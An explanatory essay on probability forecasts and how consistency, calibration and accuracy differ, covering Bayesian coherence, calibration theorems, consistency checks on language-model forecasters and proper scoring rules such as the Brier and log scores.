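# How calibration on resolved questions connects a model's internal consistency to truth

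## What does it mean for a forecaster to be consistent, calibrated or right?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement about the world, such as "it will rain in Denver tomorrow". Weather services, bookmakers, doctors and some computer programs issue such forecasts. Forecast verification, the practice of comparing forecasts with what then happened, became its own subject in the 1880s, when American scientists argued over how to grade tornado forecasts. Verification matters because a forecaster's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another and still match outcomes poorly. A forecaster can also do well on one comparison with outcomes and badly on another, so the field distinguishes consistency, calibration, discrimination and accuracy.

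### Probability as a report of belief

Most work on this subject treats a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes a statement, given the information they have. Philosophers call this strength a degree of belief, or credence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). Two forecasters can therefore give different chances of rain for the same city and day without either making a mistake in probability, if only one of them has seen a satellite picture.

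*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes a standard way to measure such beliefs by the bets a person considers fair. Someone whose probability of rain is 70% should regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. If the same person also puts 40% on no rain, they would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry. The two tickets together cost $1.10, but exactly one of them will pay a dollar, so the person loses ten cents whether or not it rains. The principle of coherence forbids accepting as fair any combination of bets that is certain to lose, and the ordinary rules of probability follow from it.

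Internal consistency, or coherence, means following the rules of probability across all of one's related answers. The chances of rain and no rain must add up to 100%, and "rain on Saturday and Sunday" can never be more probable than "rain on Saturday". Meteorologists sometimes use "consistent" differently. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, called a forecast consistent when it matched the forecaster's own best judgement. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research repeats this definition in its guide. A forecaster who privately believes the chance of rain is 10% but publishes 30% to avoid blame if it rains is inconsistent in Murphy's sense, even if all the published forecasts are coherent.

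Coherence also governs how beliefs should change with new evidence. The probability someone assigns before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the probability after seeing it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two. For example, if rain falls in a town on 20 days in every 100, the prior for rain tomorrow is 20%. Suppose the barometer dropped on the evening before 16 of those 20 wet days and 16 of the 80 dry ones. If it drops tonight, the posterior is 50%, because 16 of the 32 evenings with a drop came before rain.

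The same calculation can be done without counting days, by multiplying the prior of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. Rain gets 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and no rain gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and rescaling the two to add up to 1 gives 50% each. The rule turns a prior and some evidence into a posterior. It doesn't establish where the 20% came from or whether the barometer works, so the arithmetic would be just as correct if the barometer were broken.

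### Questions that the world can settle

People can compare a belief with the world only if they can find out what happened. A resolved question is one whose answer has become known under a rule that people agreed on beforehand. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example of a valid statement, meaning one that is either true or false. "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" is also valid, but "Red is the best color" is not.

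Passing this test is not enough to make a statement resolvable. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable. Statements about them can be true or false, but we can at best infer how probable they are. Even the Montreal question needs more detail before anyone can score a forecast of it, such as which rain gauge counts and whether a trace of drizzle at one minute to midnight makes the statement true.

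The tornado forecasts that started the argument in the 1880s had a decent rule of this kind. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps predicted, for each of 18 districts, whether conditions over the next 8 or 16 hours favoured tornadoes. According to *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996), a tornado forecast counted as correct only if at least one funnel-shaped cloud appeared and its path lay clearly inside the district within the stated hours. But Finley conceded that more than 800 reporting stations were too few for the territory, so a funnel cloud could have gone unseen and been recorded as no tornado. Modern verification has a milder form of this problem, because rain gauges and satellites also make errors. The Joint Working Group admits that meteorologists mostly ignore this, which is tolerable as long as observation errors are much smaller than forecast errors.

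### Four properties that come apart

A forecaster is calibrated if, over a whole record of forecasts, events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would. It should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same agreement should hold for every other probability the forecaster used. A single day can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. For example, a dry day after a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is compatible with calibration, because about 30% of such days should be dry.

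Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. Accuracy is how close the forecasts come to what happened, case by case. (Meteorologists often use "resolution" for discrimination or something close to it, which has nothing to do with the resolving of questions.)

The table illustrates these differences with six forecasters in an invented climate. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes the climate, in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. The first three forecasters also come from that paper, and the other three extend its example. In every row but the last, the forecaster's chance of a dry day is 100% minus the chance of rain.

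| Chance of rain given on wet days | Chance of rain given on dry days | Consistent? | Calibrated? | Separates wet days from dry? | Distance from what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes | Yes | Perfectly | None |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes | Not at all | 50 points every day |
| 75% | 25% | Yes | No | Perfectly | 25 points every day |
| 0% | 100% | Yes | No | Perfectly, but backwards | 100 points every day |
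| 90% | 90% | Yes | No | Not at all | 10 points, then 90 |
| 100%, plus 20% for "dry" | 0%, plus 100% for "dry" | No | Yes, on rain | Perfectly | None, on rain |

The forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone plan around the weather. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain. The forecaster who says 75% or 25% is miscalibrated but closer to the truth every day. A listener who has studied the record can easily correct this error by treating 75% as certain rain and 25% as certain sunshine, and could even use the forecaster who gets everything backwards by reversing each forecast. But studying a constant 50% forecast won't reveal the difference between odd and even days. Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labeling each bin, and they say the expertise is in the sorting.

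Coherence alone does not make these forecasts accurate. The forecaster who gives 90% for rain and 10% for no rain every day follows the rules of probability but is badly wrong half the time. In the last row, the rain forecasts are flawless, but the forecaster's two numbers add up to 120% on wet days. That error would matter to anyone who relied on the "dry" figure, though the table makes it look harmless.

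A forecaster can be accurate without discriminating between occasions when an event will happen and occasions when it won't. Of Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who answered "no tornado" every time would have been correct on 98.2% of the same occasions, despite giving the same answer before a tornado as before a calm day. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so almost any forecaster who rarely predicted one would have scored well. Finley's forecasts did discriminate, since tornadoes occurred on 28 of the 100 occasions when Finley predicted them, far above the usual rate, but a smaller percentage of them were correct than if Finley had always answered "no tornado".

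### Q, P_n and P*

Consistency and the other three properties apply to any forecaster, but a trained neural network may also produce a probability that differs from the one its own evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues use three symbols to distinguish these probabilities in their account of Scientist AI, a proposed design in which a network estimates how probable statements are without being trained to bring about any outcome.

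Q is the number the trained network outputs when queried. P_n is the posterior that follows by Bayes' rule from a chosen prior and a dataset of n observations. For most interesting questions, nobody can compute P_n exactly, because that would mean weighing every possible explanation of the data, so training only pushes Q towards it. P* is the unknown process that generates what really happens and determines which parts of it end up in the dataset.

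In the barometer example, the posterior, P_n, was 50%. Suppose that a network trained on the same records returns a forecast, Q, of 42% because its training stopped early. Suppose also that the records came from a neighbouring valley, and that in this town rain follows only 30% of the evenings when the barometer drops, so P* is 30%. Then Q is 8 points from P_n, and P_n is 20 points from P*. More training would move the network's forecast from 42% towards 50%, further from the truth. The two errors can partly cancel, so improving a system's inference does not always improve its forecasts.

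More computing power can close the gap between Q and P_n, but not the gap between P_n and P*, which comes from the prior, the model or the data. A simple forecaster in Dawid shows how the second gap can arise. It assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, regardless of the previous day's weather, and initially treats all values of that chance as equally likely. After r wet days out of n, its posterior probability of rain tomorrow is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

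The formula can be badly wrong when it has too little data. If the first three days on record are wet, it gives a 4/5 chance of rain the next day, even in a desert. More data would correct that error, but it doesn't help in the climate where rain comes on alternate days. After 100 days there, the formula gives 51/102, exactly 50%, and it will stay close to 50% however long the record grows, although tomorrow's weather is certain. Every calculation is correct, but the model cannot represent a pattern that links one day to the next. A bad prior can do equal damage. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the evidence.

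The two gaps need different tests. P_n is coherent because a single prior and a single rule produce all its answers. So if a network gives 70% for rain and 40% for no rain, Q must differ from P_n on at least one of them, and an engineer can tell without waiting to see whether it rains. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice Q will never be perfectly consistent. But even perfect consistency would not show that Q matches P_n, because a coherent network could match the posterior from a different prior or different data.

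A consistency check also gives no information about the distance from P_n to P*, because it compares answers only with other answers. Outcomes can give some, because they come from P*. But a record of outcomes directly tests Q, so a poor record shows that something is wrong without showing which of the two gaps caused it.

P* can't be observed directly. We see only whether it rained, and a wet day looks the same whether the chance of rain was 30% or 50%. Dawid doubts that it usually makes sense to treat a forecast as an estimate of some "true" probability for that day, and prefers to see it as an estimate of the event itself. Calibration can be measured either way, because it requires only the forecasts and the outcomes.

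These distinctions matter when an AI system's predictions decide whether something dangerous goes ahead. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and a separate layer of the system compares the predicted consequences with safety thresholds before permitting it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation behind the design, applies the same idea to answers. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated chance of harm too far. The estimate can be too low, and so let harm through, even when Q matches P_n exactly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member is correct, but nobody knows which. If nine of ten members put the risk of an action at 1% and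 the tenth puts it at 60%, averaging them, as a posterior does, gives 6.9%. A system that blocks anything above 10% would let the action proceed. If the tenth member is correct, the real risk is 60%, and checking the committee's arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

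## How much does internal consistency tell us about truth?

Outcomes can take years to arrive, so designers also look for errors by comparing one part of a system with another. Agreement between the parts is reassuring only if they are unlikely to share a mistake.

### Checking a sampler against an estimator

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, proposes a system that weighs many explanations of its data at once. A trained network called the hypothesis sampler proposes explanations, and a model called the likelihood estimator estimates their likelihoods. By Bayes' rule, the sampler should produce each explanation with a frequency proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The prior favours short explanations. It falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, so one that needs ten extra bits starts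 out about a thousand times less probable. The number of bits depends on the language used, which the paper leaves open.

The paper suggests training the sampler as a generative flow network (GFlowNet). A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object in proportion to a numerical reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the highest reward and produces little else. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the network becomes a hypothesis sampler.

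Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, gave a condition that a computer can check one hypothesis at a time. For a network that writes out a hypothesis x word by word, the condition is

Z × P(x) = R(x)

Here P(x) is the product of the probabilities the network gave to the successive words, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a learned number that is the same for every hypothesis. When several sequences of steps can build the same object, the right-hand side gains a factor that divides the reward among them. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. Whitammer and colleagues proved that a network with zero loss on every possible sequence samples exactly in proportion to the reward. In practice, training computes the loss only on the sequences it tries, so the measured loss leaves out any hypothesis that never comes up.

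Suppose an alarm goes off on a machine, and the system has to judge whether the machine is faulty or safe. The prior is 0.2 for "faulty" and 0.8 for "safe". The likelihood estimator has learned that the alarm goes off on half of faulty machines and a tenth of safe ones. The rewards are 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for "faulty" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "safe". They add up to 0.18, so the sampler should answer "faulty" 0.10/0.18 ≈ 56% of the time.

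The check detects a sampler that departs from this figure. If the sampler answered "faulty" 70% of the time, the condition would require Z to be 0.14 for one hypothesis and 0.27 for the other. No single value of Z would satisfy both, so the loss could not reach zero.

But suppose the estimator learned from poor records, and the alarm really goes off on 90% of faulty machines and only 2% of safe ones. The products are then 0.18 and 0.016, so the correct answer is 92%. The sampler and the estimator still agree on 56%. Worse, a sampler that gave the correct 92% would fail the check, and further training would pull it down to 56%.

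| Out of 1,000 machines | As the estimator has it | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines with an alarm | 100 | 180 |
| Safe machines with an alarm | 80 | 16 |
| All alarms | 180 | 196 |
| Share of alarms that mean a fault | 56% | 92% |

Counting alarms would hardly reveal the error, because the total is nearly the same in both columns. An engineer would need to watch more than 2,000 machines to reliably distinguish a rate of 18% from one of 19.6%. Opening up ten machines with alarms would be much more informative, since about nine would be faulty when the system predicted five or six.

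Existing systems can share errors in this way. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a language model to fill in the missing reasoning between a prompt and a known continuation. The reward for each candidate is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, reasoning and continuation together. If that model assigns high probability to a false explanation, a perfectly trained sampler will produce it often. *GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models* (2023) trains the sampler together with the model that supplies its reward. The data still constrain both, but the sampler does not provide an independent check on the model's explanations of the data.

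*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this limit. It says every query has a unique correct probability, but only "according to the world model". In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on a query, and the main network, Q, estimates whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a device for saving computation and "not an independent source of truth". They expect consistency to expose bad arguments, because a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion should be inconsistent with the network's other probabilities, and training penalises that inconsistency. This seems reasonable for a faulty step in an argument, but it doesn't help with a false premise that all of the network's answers share, such as the wrong alarm rates.

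### Simulated data test the sampler and not the model

Statisticians use simulation-based calibration to check whether an algorithm produces the posterior it is supposed to. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced the procedure. A computer draws a "true" answer from the prior, simulates data from the model as if that answer were correct, and runs the algorithm on those data. If the algorithm is correct, its posteriors should average out to the prior over many repetitions.

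The machine example passes the test. Out of 1,000 simulated machines, 200 are faulty, and the simulation sounds an alarm on 100 of those and on 80 safe ones. The sampler gives each machine with an alarm a 56% probability of being faulty, which matches the 100 faulty machines among those 180. Bayes' rule gives each quiet machine a 12% probability, which matches the 100 faulty machines among those 820. The average over all the machines is 20%, the same as the prior. The test uses no data from real machines, so it doesn't detect that the alarm rates are wrong. The 2018 paper limits the procedure to validating algorithms "within the scope of a given Bayesian joint distribution", meaning one combination of prior and likelihood.

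Even within that scope, a weak version of the test can miss a useless sampler. A sampler that ignored the alarm and gave 20% for every machine would also average 20%. To catch it, a tester has to compare machines with alarms against machines without. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) studies how the test's ability to catch errors depends on which quantities the tester compares. It also adds "checking" to the procedure's name because the procedure measures miscalibration but doesn't correct it.

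*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that the simulated answers must come from the prior because Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any one true value. So a sampler can pass the test and still be miscalibrated in a factory where half the machines are faulty.

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior SBC* that once real data have arrived, a statistician cares more about whether the algorithm works for that dataset than about whether it works for every dataset the prior allows. Their newer variant of the test therefore conditions on the observed data, and they demonstrated it on three models, including a neuroscience model whose posterior a neural network approximates. This tests the algorithm better, but the model still generates the simulated data, so if it has the alarm rates wrong, the simulated alarms will have them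 wrong too.

### What coherence does guarantee

Coherent forecasters can't be led into a guaranteed loss, unlike the person who put 70% on rain and 40% on no rain and lost ten cents whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who developed much of this theory, also defined coherence in terms of penalties for inaccuracy. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that the two definitions are equivalent.

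The Brier score illustrates the penalty version. It squares the difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and adds the results. If it rains, the forecaster who gave 70% for rain and 40% for dry weather gets a penalty of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If it stays dry, the penalty is 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85. Subtracting five points from each forecast gives 65% and 35%, which add up to 100%, and the penalties fall to 0.245 and 0.845. The corrected forecasts therefore score better whether or not it rains.

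In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved a theorem about a broad class of proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they actually believe. Under any of these rules, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent rival that scores better in every possible outcome. They also proved that no coherent set of forecasts has such a rival. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) builds on the theorem by measuring how far a set of beliefs is from the nearest coherent one.

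This is a real advantage, since anyone can make the correction without knowing anything about the weather. But for the same reason the gain is small, only 0.005 in the example. The theorem doesn't imply that coherent forecasters beat incoherent ones. Someone who gives 10% for rain and 90% for no rain is coherent and gets a penalty of 1.62 on a wet day, more than six times that of the incoherent forecaster. No rival beats this person in *every* possible world, because in one of them it stays dry, but they will still score badly if they live somewhere it rains every day.

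### Every coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster must also expect to be calibrated in the long run. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain for each day after learning what happened on all the days before. A critic tests the forecaster on some of these days, chosen by any rule that uses only information available the evening before. The rule might select every day, days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow a wet one. If the critic keeps choosing days forever, the forecaster must believe with probability one that the gap between the average forecast on the chosen days and the share of those days with rain will shrink to zero.

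In the proof, each day's error (the outcome minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero by the forecaster's own probabilities, given everything known beforehand. The errors therefore behave like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games. The average winnings per game tend towards zero, no matter how the gambler chooses which games to play.

A forecaster can be certain that its forecasts will be calibrated and still be wrong. If it rains on alternate days, Dawid's simple model settles at a forecast of about 50%, which looks calibrated overall. But if a critic checks only the days after a wet day, it never rains on any of them, though the forecasts for those days still average about 50%. The forecaster was certain at the start that no such mismatch would occur.

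Dawid found this disturbing. Suppose that on 80 days out of 100, the temperature in Denver is above the forecaster's median, the value it was supposed to have an even chance of exceeding. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 such days was below one in a billion. Most people would start raising their forecasts. But the forecaster already knew the record when making each new forecast, so adjusting it would mean holding two different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence. Dawid concluded that anyone who recalibrates such forecasts is incoherent.

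The theorem also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the principle that nothing possible should have a probability of zero. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one must give zero probability to being miscalibrated forever. To deal with this, Dawid suggested treating one's own beliefs like a statistical program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and replace when its record becomes poor. He admitted that this incoherent procedure was not guaranteed to do any better.

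Joseph Kadane, whose comment appeared alongside the paper, was less worried. He regarded coherence as a very mild constraint, since even someone certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day would satisfy it. He also asked what finite run of days should convince a forecaster of miscalibration, given that no finite run can contradict a claim about an infinite one. I think this is logically right but doesn't help anyone who has to decide today whether to trust the forecast.

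Dawid had left open whether some forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no coherent forecaster could be. For any such forecaster, we can imagine weather that depends on the forecast in a way that makes every forecast wrong. For example, it might rain with a probability of 80% after a forecast of 30%, and with a probability of 30% after a forecast of 70%. The forecaster would then be miscalibrated at every probability they keep using.

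In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that such failures are the norm. He considers weather in which it snows exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. A long enough stretch of this weather will push any forecaster's average error to at least 25 percentage points on either the days with low forecasts or the days with high ones, however good the forecaster's earlier record. Belot proved that, for any forecasting system, the weather sequences on which it stays calibrated form a "meagre" set, which topologists regard as negligible. Yet a Bayesian forecaster gives the sequences on which it fails a total probability of zero. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) concludes that the Bayesian account of rationality requires a kind of arrogance.

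Adam Elga, in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Belot's argument fails against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule for adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2022) argues that the topological standard is self-defeating because it demands extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. By that standard, for example, a typical endless sequence of coin tosses never settles to a stable share of heads. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that this objection relies on conditions Belot never endorsed.

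Belot's "typical" sequences are not necessarily likely, and real weather does not depend on the forecast. Belot also concedes that the result is remote from the work of practical statisticians. Still, Dawid's theorem applies equally to excellent and terrible forecasters, so an outsider can't tell which kind a coherent system is from its report that it expects to be calibrated.

### Do more consistent models forecast better?

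These theorems don't rule out a link between consistency and accuracy in practice. A forecaster that understands the world well might make fewer contradictory forecasts, in which case contradictions would be a useful warning sign of inaccuracy long before the outcomes are known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on questions with known answers. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had generated from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the training data of the tested models ended. From these they built groups of logically related questions for ten consistency checks. They put about 5,000 groups to each of a range of forecasters, based on eight language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without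 step-by-step reasoning. (One expensive model, o1-preview, got only 50 groups per check.)

They measured inconsistency in two ways. The arbitrage measure is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The frequentist measure compares the contradiction with the random noise expected from a forecaster that estimates probabilities by running simulations. They calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores. Lower is better for both inconsistency and the Brier score, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

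| Check | Site questions, arbitrage | Site questions, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| "A and B" within its logical limits | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Same answer to a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
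| A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| "A or B" within its logical limits | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The checks on conditional probabilities correlated best with accuracy. One likely reason is that they are harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules, including the ones on paraphrases and negation. But it fails the conditional rule, because it gives 50% for "A and B" when its answers for A and for B given A multiply to 25%. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same forecaster passes the "A and B" check, which also correlated well with accuracy.

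Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, though by only 0.07 on one of them. The sample of forecasters was also small, and Paleka and colleagues excluded any with a Brier score worse than always answering 50%. They also cite an earlier study that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

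Even strong models of the time often contradicted themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the site questions and 52% of the news questions. A model failed if its contradiction was at least as large as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program prompted GPT-4o mini with a question and some logically related ones, calculated the consistent set of probabilities that a bettor could use to profit most from the contradictions, and returned the adjusted answer. This reduced contradictions on the checks the program corrected for, but it did not reliably reduce them on other checks or improve accuracy. I would put more weight on this result than on the correlations, because the program changed the consistency of the answers without changing what the model knew.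 Training a model to pass consistency checks could also remove whatever link the checks had to accuracy.

### Searching a model for consistent answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses consistency to look for a language model's internal representation of truth without being given any correct answers. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and records the network's internal activity for both. It then looks for a direction in that activity that can be read as a probability of truth. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two statements, the method penalises (p₁ − (1 − p₂))², which is zero when they add up to 100%. Assigning 50% to both statements would also make this zero, so a second penalty discourages it. The researchers hoped that few features of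 a language model other than truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can pass the same test. For example, the "yes" statement could get 100% if the question mentions a bird and 0% if it doesn't, with the reverse for the "no" statement. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, and neither is ever 50%, so both penalties are zero even though mentioning a bird has nothing to do with the correct answer. In experiments, they found settings in which this and other unsupervised methods picked out the most prominent feature in the network's activity instead of knowledge. They expected later methods to face a similar problem, such as distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

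Later methods require much more than consistency between a statement and its negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximisation, which looks for a set of answers that predict one another. In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first answers every question, and the algorithm resolves any logical contradictions in favour of the more probable answers. It then splits the questions into groups, keeping logically connected ones together. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the answers to all the other groups, uses that copy to answer the group again, and resolves any new contradictions. After several rounds, the answers should fit together much better than at the start. Answers based on the bird feature would be harder to predict from one another, because a model trained on a sample of them would have to learn that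 they depended on birds.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), internal coherence maximisation, debate between models and some related techniques have matched the accuracy of training on correct answers. This is strong evidence that coherence can bring out knowledge a model already has. The paper attributes their success to a shared preference for answers with a high joint likelihood under the pretrained model, which serves as the prior. On this account, coherence prevents overfitting much as a preference for simple theories does. The paper calls the overall process semi-supervised because the coherence step uses no correct answers, but pretraining has already exposed the model to a vast amount of data about the world.

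The accuracy of the final answers depends on how well the pretrained model reflects the world. Suppose a model had learned medicine entirely from books that attributed disease to bad air. Its answers about swamps, open windows and the plague could predict one another very well, and a search for the most coherent set of answers would not favor germ theory.

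## How do proper scoring rules tie probabilities to outcomes?

Someone who believes that bad air causes disease can hold coherent opinions, so only outcomes can provide evidence against them. To learn from outcomes, we need a rule that grades each forecast against its outcome. If we count correct calls, always saying "no tornado" scores better than Finley's forecasts did. If we grade by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), we encourage exaggeration. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and says so expects to miss by 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, but would expect to miss by only 0.30 by saying 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, exaggerating never improves the expected grade.

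### Why honesty gives the best expected score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, squares the distance. If q is the forecast chance of rain, the penalty is (1 − q)² when it rains and q² when it stays dry. (The examples in the previous section added a penalty for "rain" and another for "no rain", which doubles the figure. From here on, each question has one forecast.) A forecaster whose real belief is p expects a penalty of

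p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can change only q, and the term that contains q is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 70% costs 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

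−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope as q changes is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the penalty is again lowest at q = p. The two rules differ most on confident errors. A forecast of 100% before a dry day costs 1 under the Brier score, but the log penalty is infinite.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that the honest report has a better expected score than any other. Counting correct calls is only weakly proper, because other reports can tie with the honest one. Someone who believes rain is 70% likely gets the same expected score for saying 51%, 70% or 100%, since all three count as predicting rain.

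If p is the real chance of rain, P*, instead of a belief, the same formula gives the average penalty over many such days. In the barometer example, rain followed 30% of the evenings when the barometer dropped. The average penalty would be 0.21 for forecasting 30% after each drop, 0.25 for the correctly calculated posterior of 50%, and 0.224 for the half-trained network's 42%. We can compute these averages from a record of forecasts and wet or dry days without knowing P*, and they still rank the forecasts by their distance from it.

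### The curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many proper rules, and they all have the same structure. Let G(p) be the expected penalty for an honest forecaster with belief p. For the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p), an arch that rises from zero at p = 0 to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls back to zero at p = 1. A proper rule for yes-or-no questions has the form

penalty = G(q) + G′(q)(y − q)

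where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, G′ is the slope of G, and G is concave, which means that it never bends upwards. Substituting the Brier arch gives back (1 − q)² and q².

Such a rule is proper because misreporting a belief never lowers the expected penalty. Someone who believes p but reports q has an expected penalty of G(q) + G′(q)(p − q), which is the height at p of the tangent to the arch at q. The tangent never passes below the arch, so this penalty is at least G(p), the expected penalty for reporting p.

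Conversely, every proper rule gives a concave curve. For any fixed report, the expected penalty is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is the lowest of these lines at each p, and the lowest of a set of straight lines traces a concave curve. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of proper rules for questions with finitely many answers in 1956. Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the general description in 2007.

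### Choosing a rule means choosing which errors count

Suppose a town can grit a road for $1,000, and ice on an untreated road causes $10,000 of damage. Gritting is worthwhile when the chance of ice is above 10%. The town wastes $1,000 if it grits and no ice forms, and loses $9,000 more than gritting would have cost if it doesn't grit and ice forms. Divided by $10,000, these losses are t = 0.1 for a false alarm and 1 − t = 0.9 for a miss, where t is also the probability threshold for gritting.

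Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that a proper rule amounts to a weighted mix of decisions like this one, at every threshold from 0 to 1. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, then

penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, for t from q to 1

penalty if it does not = ∫ t w(t) dt, for t from 0 to q

When ice forms after a forecast of q, the first integral adds up the losses of towns with thresholds above q, which left their roads untreated. When no ice forms, the second integral adds up the money that towns with thresholds below q wasted on treatment. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score. The log score's weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so the two rules differ most on very small and very large probabilities.

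A forecast of 5% when the real chance is 15% harms only the towns with thresholds between those two figures, since the others would make the same decision either way. The penalty for the error therefore depends on how much weight the rule puts on that range. The table gives the average extra penalty for two errors of ten percentage points. It includes two rules from the Beta family, whose weights follow a hump-shaped curve that peaks at a threshold of 12.5% for Beta(2,8) and 50% for Beta(8,8). The rules use different scales, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

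| Rule | Forecast 5%, real chance 15% | Forecast 50%, real chance 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Log | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00001 | 0.015 |

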